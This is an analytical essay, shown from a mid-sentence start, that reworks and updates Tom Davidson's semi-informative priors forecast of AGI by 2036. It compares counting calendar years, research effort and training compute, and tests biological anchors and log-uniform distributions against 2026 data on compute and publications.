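year-equivalents. Davidson estimates actual growth at 11%, which makes *r* equal to ln 1.11/ln 1.043, or about 2.5. The 64 years before 2020 become 159 failures and the next 16 years become 40 further trials. With *b* still at 299, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

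**16*r* / (299 + 80*r*)** = 39.7/497.3 ≈ 8%

That is Davidson's central estimate for research effort, nearly double the 4.2% for calendar years. The chance rises by less than the full factor of 2.5 because faster growth also means more attempts have already failed. Without updating on those failures, it would be 11.7%.

The formula also reproduces his results for other growth rates.

| Actual growth | Year-equivalents per year, if 4.3% is expected | AGI by 2036, if 4.3% is expected | AGI by 2036, if 8.6% is expected |
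|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.7 | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 7% | 1.6 | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 11% | 2.5 | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| 16% | 3.5 | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| 21% | 4.5 | 11% | 7.6% |

Davidson gives 7.9% where the formula gives 8.0%, and the other figures agree. The last column of his appendix table is headed 4.3%, but its numbers fit only 8.6%. When he also varies the first-trial probability, he gets a range from 2% (1/1000 with 7% growth) to 15% (1/100 with 16% growth).

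The result is also much more sensitive to the number of virtual successes than it was with calendar years, since there are more failures to learn from. Reducing that number from 1 to 0.5 lowers the central estimate from 7.9% to 5.8%.

The expected rate deserves as much scrutiny as the actual one. Davidson took 8.6% from the high end of the growth rates for individual fields in Bloom's data. Large, mature fields dominate a national total, which he acknowledges is a good reason to go above 4.3%. The total could grow by 4.3% with a few big fields growing by 1% and many small ones by 8%. AI was a very small field in 1956, and the technologies in his reference classes also started small. If they typically grew by 8% or 9% on the way to success, his 1/300 already includes that growth, and using 4.3% as the expected rate counts some of it twice.

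The forecast could also be too low because the model leaves out why research grows. People join a field partly because it is doing well, so rapid growth in AI research is some evidence that earlier research succeeded. Davidson points out that none of his three units accounts for this. New researchers count only as extra attempts, even though their arrival also suggests something about how close the field is to success.

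The number of researchers can't grow forever, either. Davidson calculates that a field of about 22,000 researchers growing by 12.9% a year would reach 360 million by 2100, or about 5% of today's world population. Once the number levels off, each further 1% increase in total research effort takes longer than the last, unless AI systems add to the research workforce. If growth continues at 4.3% until 2100 and then stops, the next 1.2 million years count as only about 257 year-equivalents. Davidson finds that 41% of the probability would still lie beyond that point. He welcomes a long tail because it expresses deep uncertainty, though it again depends on assuming that the logarithmic scale applies to amounts of effort far outside anyone's experience.

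### How fast AI research is growing

Davidson wanted the growth rate of the number of AI researchers, preferably adjusted for their quality, but found no source that reported it. He collected substitutes instead:

- Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018.
- A 2017 study by the technology company Tencent counted 200,000 researchers, which implies 17% a year if there were ten in 1956.
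- The 22,400 researchers who published in 2019 imply 13% on the same assumption.
- Figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, show AI publications growing by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but by only 3% in the last ten of those years.
- The 2019 edition of the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, shows peer-reviewed AI papers rising from 10,319 to 88,429 over 20 years, or by 11.4% a year.

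He preferred the last of these and rounded it to 11%. The spread among the estimates is a concern. Two of the sources count publications over overlapping periods but give very different results, and the estimates based on the size of the field depend on a guess about how many researchers it had in 1956. If it had 100 that year instead of ten, the 13% estimate falls to 9%.

Using papers also creates a mismatch, because the 4.3% benchmark measures growth in researchers. The 2019 AI Index allows a fairer comparison. It found that AI's share of all peer-reviewed papers tripled over the same 20 years, a rise of 5.7% a year. Since the number of AI papers grew by 11.4% a year, papers in general grew by about 5.4% a year (1.114 / 1.057 ≈ 1.054). If a typical year means 5.4% growth in papers, *r* is 2.1 and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7.1%. Davidson's result holds up fairly well, although the comparison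 covers only two decades.

More recent figures suggest slower growth. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows AI publications in computer science rising from roughly 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, or about 8.8% a year, with growth of 6.3% in the final year. This series isn't a continuation of the one Davidson used, since it covers only English-language work and includes papers posted online before peer review. If AI research had always grown by 8.8% a year, the formula would give 7.0% by 2036, and at 6.3% it would give 5.6%.

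A slowdown after 2020 has less effect than those figures suggest, because the unit measures growth in the accumulated total. If the number of researchers grew by 11% a year until 2020 and by 8.8% afterwards, the total would still be growing by 11% in 2020 and would slow only gradually, so the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 7.3%. A speed-up also affects the total gradually. If growth jumped from 11% to 16% in 2020, the forecast would be 9.7%. This is about the same as if growth had been 16% all along, because there would be fewer past failures but also fewer future trials, and the two effects almost exactly cancel.

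Publication counts may understate recent effort because they miss research that stays inside companies. Stanford HAI reports that companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and that leading developers now withhold training code, dataset sizes and other details they used to publish. The survey's headcount points to a larger field, with 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025 and about 520,000 across the 21 countries it lists, which don't include China. Growth from ten people in 1956 to 520,000 would be 17% a year, which gives a forecast of 10%. If the field started with 100 people, growth would be 13% a year. But this headcount also includes people identified through datasets and models they released, so it is probably broader than the counts available to Davidson.

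Other figures in the survey are less useful here. Attendance at 16 major conferences reached about 101,000 in 2025, but the total includes online participants, whom organisers find hard to count. United Nations University's summary of the survey highlights a 26% rise in AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, but this measures how much scientists in other fields use AI, so it doesn't belong in a count of attempts to build it.

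Davidson's 11% growth rate therefore looks somewhat high compared with recent paper counts and somewhat low compared with recent headcounts. Growth rates from 6.3% to 17% give a 5.6% to 10% chance of AGI by 2036, so the actual growth rate matters less than its wide range suggests. The growth rate expected of a young field matters as much. If that rate is 8.6%, and AI research grows by the 8.8% that recent publications suggest, then each year counts as 1.02 year-equivalents and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.3%, almost exactly what Davidson got by counting calendar years.

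## Counting training compute instead of years

Counting researchers leaves out the computers they use. A dollar bought about 100 billion times as much computation in 2020 as in 1956, and by 2020 developers were spending millions of dollars to train a single system. Forecasters who think computation drives AI progress will want to count it.

### A trial is a new record

Davidson defines a compute trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop one AI system. The next trial takes another 10²¹ FLOP if the record is 10²³ FLOP, and another 10²³ if the record is 10²⁵. Every doubling of the record contains about 70 trials, wherever it starts.

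Ideally he would count all the compute that AI research has ever used, including experiments and abandoned models. That total is harder to measure and forecast, so he uses the compute of the largest training run so far instead. Because a trial is a percentage increase in compute, this works as long as the largest run stays a roughly constant fraction of the total.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models took 9.6% of it. The shares were 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Even if the whole field moved from the highest of these shares to the lowest, total compute would grow by only 1.2 doublings more than the record, which is small compared with the 59 doublings since 1956. These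 are shares of spending, though, and experiments tend to get fewer FLOP per dollar than final runs.

A bigger weakness is that this method counts no trials in a year when the compute record doesn't rise, even if developers train hundreds of models just below it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five leading developers use, which is closer to what Davidson wanted. But those totals include compute used to serve customers, and they can't provide a history back to 1956.

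The justification for the unit is the same as for cumulative research. Davidson takes Jones's equation and replaces the number of researchers with the rate at which the compute record, *C*, is rising:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* (d*C*/d*t*) *A*^φ

Integrating as before gives *A* = *kC*^*m*. The logarithmic scale again depends on the assumption that equal percentage steps in technology are equally promising.

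The choice of scale matters even more here, because compute grows so fast. If every additional FLOP were a trial, 80% of the probability would fall within a factor of 81, as it does for raw researcher-years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 81 in under three years, so the forecaster would have to be 80% sure that AGI will arrive in a particular three-year window.

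### The exchange rate between research and compute

Historical technologies weren't developed using training compute, so Davidson can't use them to set a first-trial probability for this unit. He instead starts from his research-based calibration and converts it with an exchange rate, *X*, the number of doublings of the compute record that have the same chance of producing AGI as one doubling of cumulative researcher-years. A higher *X* means that each doubling of compute has a lower chance of producing AGI.

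Davidson estimates *X* from an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 doublings. If cumulative research was growing by 11% a year, it doubled about once in that time. One doubling of research was therefore worth about 5.5 doublings of compute, and he uses 5 as his central value.

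He thinks this may be too low, because the analysis doesn't capture some of what researchers contribute, such as new architectures. It could also be too high. If cumulative research grew by 21% a year, as attendance at the largest conferences suggests, it nearly doubled twice in seven years and *X* is only 2.8. If it grew by 6.3% a year, *X* would be 8.9. All of these figures come from one benchmark.

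Davidson argues that a value of 5 is compatible with compute driving most AI progress, because compute can matter less per doubling than research but double much more often. Recent figures support him. Compute growing fivefold a year doubles 2.3 times a year, while research growing at 11% a year takes more than six years to double once. With *X* = 5, a year of that research growth is worth only 0.75 doublings of compute, about a third of what compute itself contributes.

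The exchange rate also has to stay constant. Suppose the level of technology is *A* = *R*^α × *C*^β, where *R* is cumulative research and *C* is compute. Doubling *R* multiplies technology by 2^α, and *X* doublings of *C* multiply it by 2^(*X*β), so *X* = α/β makes them equal. (Davidson's footnote inverts this fraction, but his calculations follow the definition.) In this equation, a given percentage increase in compute always replaces a fixed percentage increase in research, however much of either the field already has. If researchers and machines are harder to substitute for each other than this, *X* changes as compute outpaces research. Compute has grown by nearly 18 orders of magnitude since 1956, so applying an exchange rate from seven recent years to that whole range is a bold assumption.

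### Counting the doublings

Like the count of research, this count can't start from zero. Davidson starts it at the amount of compute that one dollar bought in 1956, and assumes this was not enough for AGI. By 2020, the price of a FLOP had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and the largest training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million, or 6.7 orders of magnitude more than a dollar. That run therefore used 17.7 orders of magnitude more compute than the starting amount.

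For the years to 2036, Davidson borrows a projection from Cotra's draft that the price of compute will fall by another two orders of magnitude. In his conservative case, the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million. He calls this conservative because spending on the largest runs grew more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. In his aggressive case, the largest run costs $100 billion, the high end of a tentative forecast by Cotra. He considers that much spending plausible only if earlier systems make enough money to justify it.

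| Period | Orders of magnitude from spending | From price | Total | Doublings | Year-equivalents at *X* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 to 2020 | 6.7 | 11 | 17.7 | 59 | 193 |
| 2020 to 2036, $100 million | 1.3 | 2 | 3.3 | 11 | 36.5 |
| 2020 to 2036, $100 billion | 4.3 | 2 | 6.3 | 21 | 69.3 |

The last column comes from the growth rate of a typical research field. At 4.3% a year, cumulative research takes 16.5 years to double, so one doubling of research counts as 16.5 year-equivalents and one doubling of compute counts as 16.5/*X*. With *X* = 5, that is 3.3. The formula for the chance of AGI by 2036 is the same as before, with *b* still at 299:

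- $100 million: 36.5/(299 + 193 + 36.5) ≈ 6.9%
- $100 billion: 69.3/(299 + 193 + 69.3) ≈ 12.3%

Davidson's tables give 7.0% and 13%, and he averages the two cases to 9.5%. The table for the aggressive case is mislabeled "$100 million", so both forecasts appear to assume the same spending. Reducing the number of virtual successes from 1 to 0.5 would lower the average to about 7%.

The arbitrary $1 starting point has little effect. Davidson finds that starting from $10 or $100 raises the result by only about one or two percentage points, and with his central inputs the formula gives a rise of half a point or less. He also gives inconsistent figures for the fall in computing prices, 11 orders of magnitude in the main text and 13.5 in a footnote. The larger figure would add 27 year-equivalents of failure and lower the two forecasts to 6.6% and 11.8%. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error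 of more than a hundredfold in the 1956 price of computing lowers the forecasts by only half a percentage point.

The exchange rate matters much more.

| *X* | AGI by 2036, $100 million | AGI by 2036, $100 billion | Compute requirement with even odds in 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 22% | 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| 5 | 7.0% | 13% | 10³³ FLOP |
| 10 | 4.4% | 8.1% | 3 × 10⁶⁰ FLOP |

The forecasts are Davidson's, and the last column converts *b*, a forecaster's median in 1956, into FLOP. At *X* = 1, *b* is 299 year-equivalents, which is only 18 doublings, so she would have given even odds that AGI needs less than $300,000 worth of computing at 1956 prices. This is hard to believe, and the same inputs also imply a 76% chance of AGI by 2020, when it had not arrived. At *X* = 10, she would have given even odds that AGI needs more than 10⁶⁰ FLOP, which amounts to a strong opinion that compute won't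 be enough.

With *X* = 5, the median requirement before counting failures is 10³³ FLOP, which looks sensible by comparison. Including the 193 failed year-equivalents up to 2020 raises it to about 3 × 10⁶⁸ FLOP, nearly 39 orders of magnitude more than the $100 billion run would use. As with research effort, the upper half of the distribution is in practice a probability that AGI is out of reach. A forecaster who finds that too pessimistic needs some independent idea of how much compute is enough.

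### Where the extra probability comes from

Davidson attributes the higher forecast to the number of trials he expects before 2036, since compute is getting cheaper and spending is rising. This is clearly right in the $100 billion case, where trials are more frequent after 2020 than before. At *X* = 5, the average year contained 3.0 year-equivalents before 2020 and contains 4.3 after it.

In the $100 million case, each coming year contains only 2.3 year-equivalents, fewer than the past average. The forecast is still above the 4.2% for calendar years because 2.3 is more than 1 and because, with a *b* of 299, the extra failures lower the forecast by less than the extra chances raise it. But it is below the 8% for research effort, which has 2.5 year-equivalents in every year, past and future.

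So switching to compute raises the forecast by less than Davidson's headline figures suggest. Averaged over both spending levels, the switch raises it from 8% to 9.5%. Most of the remaining rise to 15% comes from using biology-based estimates of the compute requirement, and from starting the count later, as some of those estimates require.

The calibration also depends on how fast young fields typically grow, which was already uncertain in the count of researchers. If they grow by 8.6% a year instead of 4.3%, cumulative research doubles in 8.4 years and each doubling of compute counts for half as much. This has nearly the same effect as raising *X* from 5 to 10. The forecasts fall to 4.5% and 8.2%, which puts their average below Davidson's 8% for research effort.

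At the other extreme, a low *X* can overwhelm even a very pessimistic starting point. These are Davidson's results for the $100 billion case:

| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/3000 | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting years | 0.52% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| Counting compute, *X* = 10 | 1.1% | 3.1% | 8.1% | 15% |
| Counting compute, *X* = 5 | 2.1% | 5.5% | 13% | 20% |
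| Counting compute, *X* = 1 | 8.1% | 15% | 22% | 25% |

A forecaster who counts years cuts her estimate by a factor of six when she moves from 1/100 to 1/1000. If she counts training compute instead, with *X* = 1, she cuts it by less than half. Each doubling of compute then counts as 16.5 years of ordinary research, so the record up to 2020 contains 966 year-equivalents and the next 16 years contain another 347. With numbers this large, even a *b* of 999 no longer dominates the denominator.

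If *b* were negligible, only the ratio of future to past growth would matter. In the $100 billion case, compute grows by 6.3 orders of magnitude on top of the past 17.7, so the forecast could not exceed 6.3/24, or 26%, however low *X* was. In the $100 million case the maximum is 3.3/21, or 16%, which is lower than the 20% maximum for calendar years. Counting compute therefore gives a high forecast only if its growth is expected to speed up.

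### How fast compute has grown since 2020

Growth has sped up. In Davidson's two cases, the record grows 1.6-fold or 2.5-fold a year between 2020 and 2036. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has actually grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from fourfold to sixfold.

The largest training run with a published compute estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Davidson's conservative case reaches 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2036, so training compute grew nearly as much in five years as he had allowed for in sixteen.

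Spending rose much faster than he assumed. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million, nearly five times his conservative figure for 2036. Spending had risen by 2.0 orders of magnitude since GPT-3, and the price of a FLOP had fallen by 1.2. Some of the apparent price drop may come from different methods of estimating the two costs. Epoch AI's trends, fivefold annual growth in compute and 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs, imply that a FLOP became about six times cheaper in five years, compared with 16 times between GPT-3 and Grok 4. The Grok 4 figures also rely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls vague.

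Davidson's aggressive case no longer looks extreme. It requires a training run of 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2036. To reach that from Grok 4's level, the compute used in the largest run would have to grow only 1.9-fold a year. If it kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach that level around the end of 2029.

There are reasons to expect growth in training compute to slow. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and developers can't lengthen them indefinitely. Without that third, fivefold annual growth would fall to 2.9-fold. Leading developers have also increased their share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Once that share stops rising, their growth has to fall towards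 that of the total supply, and the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Both rates are still above 1.9-fold, although neither is certain to last a decade.

Construction plans also support this for the next few years. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. That is about eleven times the capacity of the largest site in late 2025, which means capacity would more than triple each year.

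The $100 billion cost is harder to imagine than the amount of compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If final training runs stayed at about a tenth of research compute, as Denain and Wu found for OpenAI, a developer that spent $100 billion on them would spend $1 trillion on all its research compute. But 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP may cost less than $100 billion. If compute per dollar improves from Grok 4's level by 33% a year, as Davidson assumed, the run would cost about $23 billion in 2036. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI has measured for AI chips since 2023, it would cost between $6 billion and $7 billion.

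The count is getting harder to keep up to date. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and there seems to be no larger public estimate for any closed model released in 2026. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from the model's benchmark scores. This is a problem for Davidson's method in particular, because the method deliberately leaves out how capable the systems are.

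Because the scale is logarithmic, missing an unannounced model would change the count only slightly. If such a model used five times as much compute as Grok 4, the count would be missing 2.3 doublings. At *X* = 5, that would add fewer than 8 year-equivalents to the about 228 counted since 1956.

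## Setting the start and end of the scale

The count of failures could start at dates other than 1956. Davidson defines the start as a time such that the lack of AGI before it gives us very little information about the chance of success after it. He tries five dates, from the dawn of settled societies to the year 2000. These are his results when each calendar year is a trial.

| Start of the count | Reason for choosing it | AGI by 2036, first-trial probability 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
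|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $1 billion could first buy about as much computing power as a human brain has | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | AI research began | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | Engineers built the first digital computer | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to express reasoning in symbols | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

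In the formula *m*/(*b* + *n* + *m*), the start date affects only *n*, the number of failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, *b* is 99. Counting from 2000 gives 20 failures, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/135, or 12%. Counting from 5000 BC gives about 7,020 failures, and the chance falls to 16/7,135, or about 0.2%. In the right-hand column *b* is 999, so having 75 failures instead of 20 barely changes the chance.

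The table keeps the first-trial probability fixed while the start date changes, which is easier to defend for late dates than for early ones. Davidson's reference classes suggest how long a serious research field takes to succeed after it begins. If nobody could make a serious attempt at AGI before 2000, trials should be counted from 2000. No research field was working on AGI in 5000 BC, so a probability taken from research fields has no obvious meaning for that start date.

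A reader who commented on Epoch AI's explainer denied that "first trial" has a clear meaning. That is fair, but the vagueness has little effect on the forecast if it covers only a decade or so. Starting in 1945 instead of 1956 lowers the forecast by at most half a percentage point in this table. A late start can also correct a known fault of the model, which is that it makes AGI most likely in the first year. Davidson suggests that someone who thinks AGI had no chance in the first ten years could start counting in 1966. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this raises the forecast from 4.2% to 4.3%.

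The start date has a larger effect when the forecaster counts research effort, because a later start discards more failed trials. Davidson finds that starting in 2000 raises his central estimate for research effort from 8% to 10% and his high estimate from 15% to 25%.

### Giving ancient years less weight

In the 5000 BC row, which counts seven thousand years of people trying to automate their work, even an optimist ends up near 0.2%. Epoch AI points out that this pessimistic result assumes a year in the ancient world had the same chance of producing AGI as a year today.

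Davidson drops that assumption by giving each year a weight. He sets the average weight of the years from 1956 to 2020 to 1, so that the recent record still contains 64 trials, and then adds up the weights of all the years before 1956. He tries three kinds of weight:

- The world's population in that year, on the idea that twice as many people should make twice as much technological progress.
- The percentage growth of the world economy in that year. He considers this a better guide to technological progress, though harder to measure for ancient times.
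- The percentage growth of French GDP per person, as a measure of technological progress in advanced countries. He chose France because it has usable data and was close to the frontier in both Roman and modern times.

| Weight | Trials from 5000 BC to 1956 | AGI by 2036, first-trial probability 1/2 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (every year counts as 1) | about 6,960 | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
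| Population | 168 | 6.4% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Economic growth | 220 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Technological progress | 139 | 7.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Zero before 1956 | 0 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |

If the start date stays at 5000 BC but the trial unit changes from years to something closer to human effort or progress, nearly seven thousand trials become between 139 and 220. The forecast at 1/100 then rises from 0.22% back to between 4% and 5%. Weighting by population amounts to counting person-years. Weighting by percentage growth puts the count on a logarithmic scale, and the 220 trials imply that the world economy went through about three and a half times as many doublings before 1956 as it has since.

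The weights are rough. Davidson expects the French figures to understate ancient progress, because better technology then often increased population instead of income. Correcting for this would add trials before 1956 and lower the forecast somewhat. Still, three quite different weights give trial counts within a factor of 1.6 of each other.

An early start is also equivalent to a lower first-trial probability. The forecast depends only on the sum *b* + *n*, so virtual failures assumed in the prior have the same effect as failures counted from early history. A forecaster who starts in 5000 BC at 1/100 and counts 139 failures before 1956 has the same beliefs as one who starts in 1956 at 1/239. Davidson's general version of this rule multiplies the earlier failures by the number of virtual successes, whereas his own updating formula divides them by it, but the two agree when there is one virtual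 success. A forecaster who favors an early start can therefore keep 1956 and choose a lower first-trial probability.

An earlier start mostly lowers optimists' forecasts. The forecast of someone who began with Laplace's even odds would fall from 20% to between 5% and 7%, while that of someone who began at 1/1000 would barely change. Davidson concludes that the record of failure can't justify a forecast much below 1%, however early the count starts.

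### A scale that needs two ends

The trial model needs a start but no end. Its probability thins out as trials accumulate, and however large the number of trials, some probability lies beyond it. The log-uniform distribution needs both. If the compute requirement *x* lies between a lower end *L* and an upper end *H*, its density is

1 / (*x* ln(*H*/*L*))

The density is proportional to 1/*x*, so it falls tenfold whenever *x* rises tenfold. Each order of magnitude is also ten times as wide as the one before, so every full order of magnitude inside the range has the same probability. The probability that the requirement lies between two amounts *c* and *d* in the range from *L* to *H* is ln(*d*/*c*)/ln(*H*/*L*), which for a given range depends only on the ratio *d*/*c*.

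The constant ln(*H*/*L*) makes the total probability 1, and it is finite only if the scale has both a lower end *L* and an upper end *H*. The area under 1/*x* is about 2.3 for every order of magnitude, so the total is infinite if the scale has no upper end. The total is also infinite if the scale has no lower end, because there are infinitely many orders of magnitude between any positive number and zero. Sevilla and Erdil had to add a virtual success to deal with this problem at the lower end.

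### Why trials can't imitate it

It might seem that a forecaster could get the same result by treating each order of magnitude as a trial. Davidson has an example that shows why she can't. Suppose she is certain that AGI needs more than 10²⁰ FLOP and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. There are 20 orders of magnitude in between, so with one virtual success her choice of *b* has to satisfy

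20/(*b* + 20) = 0.9

This makes *b* about 2.2. The chance that AGI needs less than 10²³ FLOP is then 3/(2.2 + 3), or 57%. More than half of her probability falls in the first three orders of magnitude, though she meant only that the answer is probably somewhere among the twenty.

Adding virtual successes helps a little. With infinitely many, the forecaster is so sure of the chance per trial that failures don't change her estimate of it. The table compares both versions with a log-uniform distribution that also puts 90% of the probability between the two ends.

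| AGI needs no more than | One virtual success | Infinitely many | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 80% | 65% | 41% |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 87% | 82% | 68% |
| 10⁴⁰ FLOP | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Greater confidence in the upper end makes the problem worse. If the forecaster is 95% sure instead of 90%, the trial model with one virtual success gives a 49% chance that AGI needs less than 10²¹ FLOP and a 74% chance that it needs less than 10²³. (Davidson puts both slightly higher.) This is odd, because evidence about 10⁴⁰ FLOP should have little effect on her estimate for 10²¹.

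The long tail causes this. With one virtual success, the probability per trial falls to a quarter of its starting value by the time the total reaches 50%. To leave only 10% beyond the upper end, the forecaster has to put nearly all the remaining probability close to the lower end. Davidson therefore recommends a different distribution for forecasters who believe in a particular upper end.

### From two weeks of a brain to all of evolution

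In one case, Davidson sets the lower end of the scale at about 10²¹ FLOP, the computation needed to run a system as powerful as the human brain for two weeks. He reasons that the first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least that long to find the bugs. He sets the upper end at 10⁴¹ FLOP, a figure from Cotra's draft for the computation that took place in animals' nervous systems over all of evolution.

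He puts 80% of the probability between these ends and leaves 20% for requirements above 10⁴¹. The forecast then takes three steps:

1. The range covers 20 orders of magnitude, so each one gets 80%/20, or 4%.
2. By 2020 the largest training run had covered 2.7 of them without producing AGI. This rules out 10.8% of the original probability and leaves 89.2%, so each remaining order of magnitude now has 4%/0.892, or about 4.5%.
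3. If the largest run in 2036 costs $100 million, it covers another 3.3 orders of magnitude and the chance of AGI is 3.3 × 4.5%, or 15%. If it costs $100 billion, it covers 6.3 and the chance is 28%.

Davidson says elsewhere that GPT-3 used about 300 times the compute at the lower end, which is 2.5 orders of magnitude, not 2.7. The results are 15% and 28% with either figure.

If the same 80% were spread evenly over a linear scale of FLOP up to 10⁴¹, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be about one in 190 trillion in the $100 million case and about one in 190 billion in the $100 billion case. The chances are this small because nearly all the probability lies near the top of the range or above it, as in the earlier invented example.

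### Moving the ends

Both end points are rough estimates, so it matters how much the forecast depends on them. These results use the same three steps with different end points, still leaving 20% of the probability above the upper one.

| Range of the log-uniform distribution | AGI by 2036, $100 million | AGI by 2036, $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP (Davidson) | 15% | 28% |
| 10¹⁸ to 10⁴¹ | 14% | 27% |
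| 10²³ to 10⁴¹ | 15% | 29% |
| 10²¹ to 10⁴⁴ | 13% | 24% |
| 10²¹ to 10³⁸ | 18% | 34% |
| 10²¹ to 10³⁵ | 22% | 43% |

The lower end of the range has little effect on the forecast, because developers have already passed it and everything between it and the current record is ruled out wherever the range began. If all the probability lay between the two ends, the lower end would have no effect, and the forecast would be the number of orders of magnitude developers are expected to cover by 2036 divided by the number left between the current record and the top. Here the lower end has a slight effect only because each failure shifts some belief towards the 20% of the probability that lies above 10⁴¹.

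The upper end matters more, but on the logarithmic scale a thousandfold change in it moves the forecast by only two to six percentage points. On the linear scale, raising it a thousandfold would make the forecast a thousand times smaller. The logarithmic scale is therefore less sensitive to bad estimates, which is a practical advantage, especially when the estimate is for the whole of evolution.

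The probability a forecaster leaves above the top of the range deserves at least as much attention as where she puts the top. The forecasts would be 19% and 36% with no probability above 10⁴¹, and 8.8% and 17% with half of it there. Davidson's figure of 20% is a judgment, and raising it to 50% changes the forecasts more than moving the top from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁴ does.

### The lifetime and evolutionary anchors

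Davidson also uses the biological figures in two calculations that keep the trial model. In both, he sets *b* so that AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived by the time the biological amount is reached.

The evolutionary anchor starts the count at 10²¹ FLOP and gives AGI even odds of arriving by 10⁴¹. Measured in orders of magnitude, *b* is 20, *n* is 2.7 and *m* is 3.3 or 6.3:

- $100 million: 3.3/(20 + 2.7 + 3.3) ≈ 13%
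- $100 billion: 6.3/(20 + 2.7 + 6.3) ≈ 22%

This is lower than the log-uniform case, but not because of the shape of the distribution. The two calculations also use different probabilities that as much computation as evolution used would be enough. Changing one assumption at a time separates the effect of this difference from the effect of the shape.

| Chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP is enough | Trial model ($100 million, $100 billion) | Log-uniform ($100 million, $100 billion) |
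|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13%, 22% | 8.8%, 17% |
| 80% | 30%, 45% | 15%, 28% |

With the same confidence in the upper end, the trial model always gives the higher forecast, because it concentrates probability near the start, where developers still are. Davidson's log-uniform case comes out above his evolutionary anchor only because he was more confident in its upper end. He says he kept the anchor at 50% partly to be conservative and partly because the trial model works so badly with a firm upper end, as the bottom left cell shows.

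The lifetime anchor uses a much smaller amount of computation, the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP that a person's brain performs from birth to age 30. Under this anchor, AGI has even odds of arriving by the time the largest training run uses that much. The count starts from one dollar's worth of computing in 1956, as in Davidson's conversion from research effort, because the anchor is based on the idea that AGI might need far less computing power than a brain. Davidson's results are 8.9% and 16%.

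GPT-3 came within a factor of about three of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a forecaster who used the lifetime anchor in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI by 2020 at roughly a half. She should be surprised that it hadn't arrived. To measure this surprise, Davidson starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. By 2020 this rises to 38% if the alternative is the lifetime anchor, but only to 22% if it is the evolutionary anchor or the log-uniform case, because those two methods start so late that they count hardly any failures by then.

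He rejects a fourth combination, which would start the count at 10²¹ FLOP and assign a 50% chance to AGI by 10²⁴ FLOP. That would put half the probability into three orders of magnitude and make the chance of AGI by 2036 between 30% and 50%. He thinks such speculative figures don't justify that much confidence.

### How the average reaches 15%

Davidson's 15% for training compute is an average of four methods, with equal weight on each and on the two levels of spending.

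| Method | Start of the count | $100 million | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion from research effort, *X* = 5 | One dollar of compute in 1956 | 7.0% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | One dollar of compute in 1956 | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 10²¹ FLOP | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 10²¹ FLOP | 15% | 28% |
| Average | | 11% | 20% |

Much of the spread comes from where the count starts. The two methods that start in 1956 average 11% across both levels of spending, and the two that start at 10²¹ FLOP average 19.5%. Davidson estimates that the late start alone raises the evolutionary anchor from about 12% to 17%. The conversion from research effort would also rise, to 9.9% and 17%, if it counted from 10²¹ FLOP with *b* unchanged.

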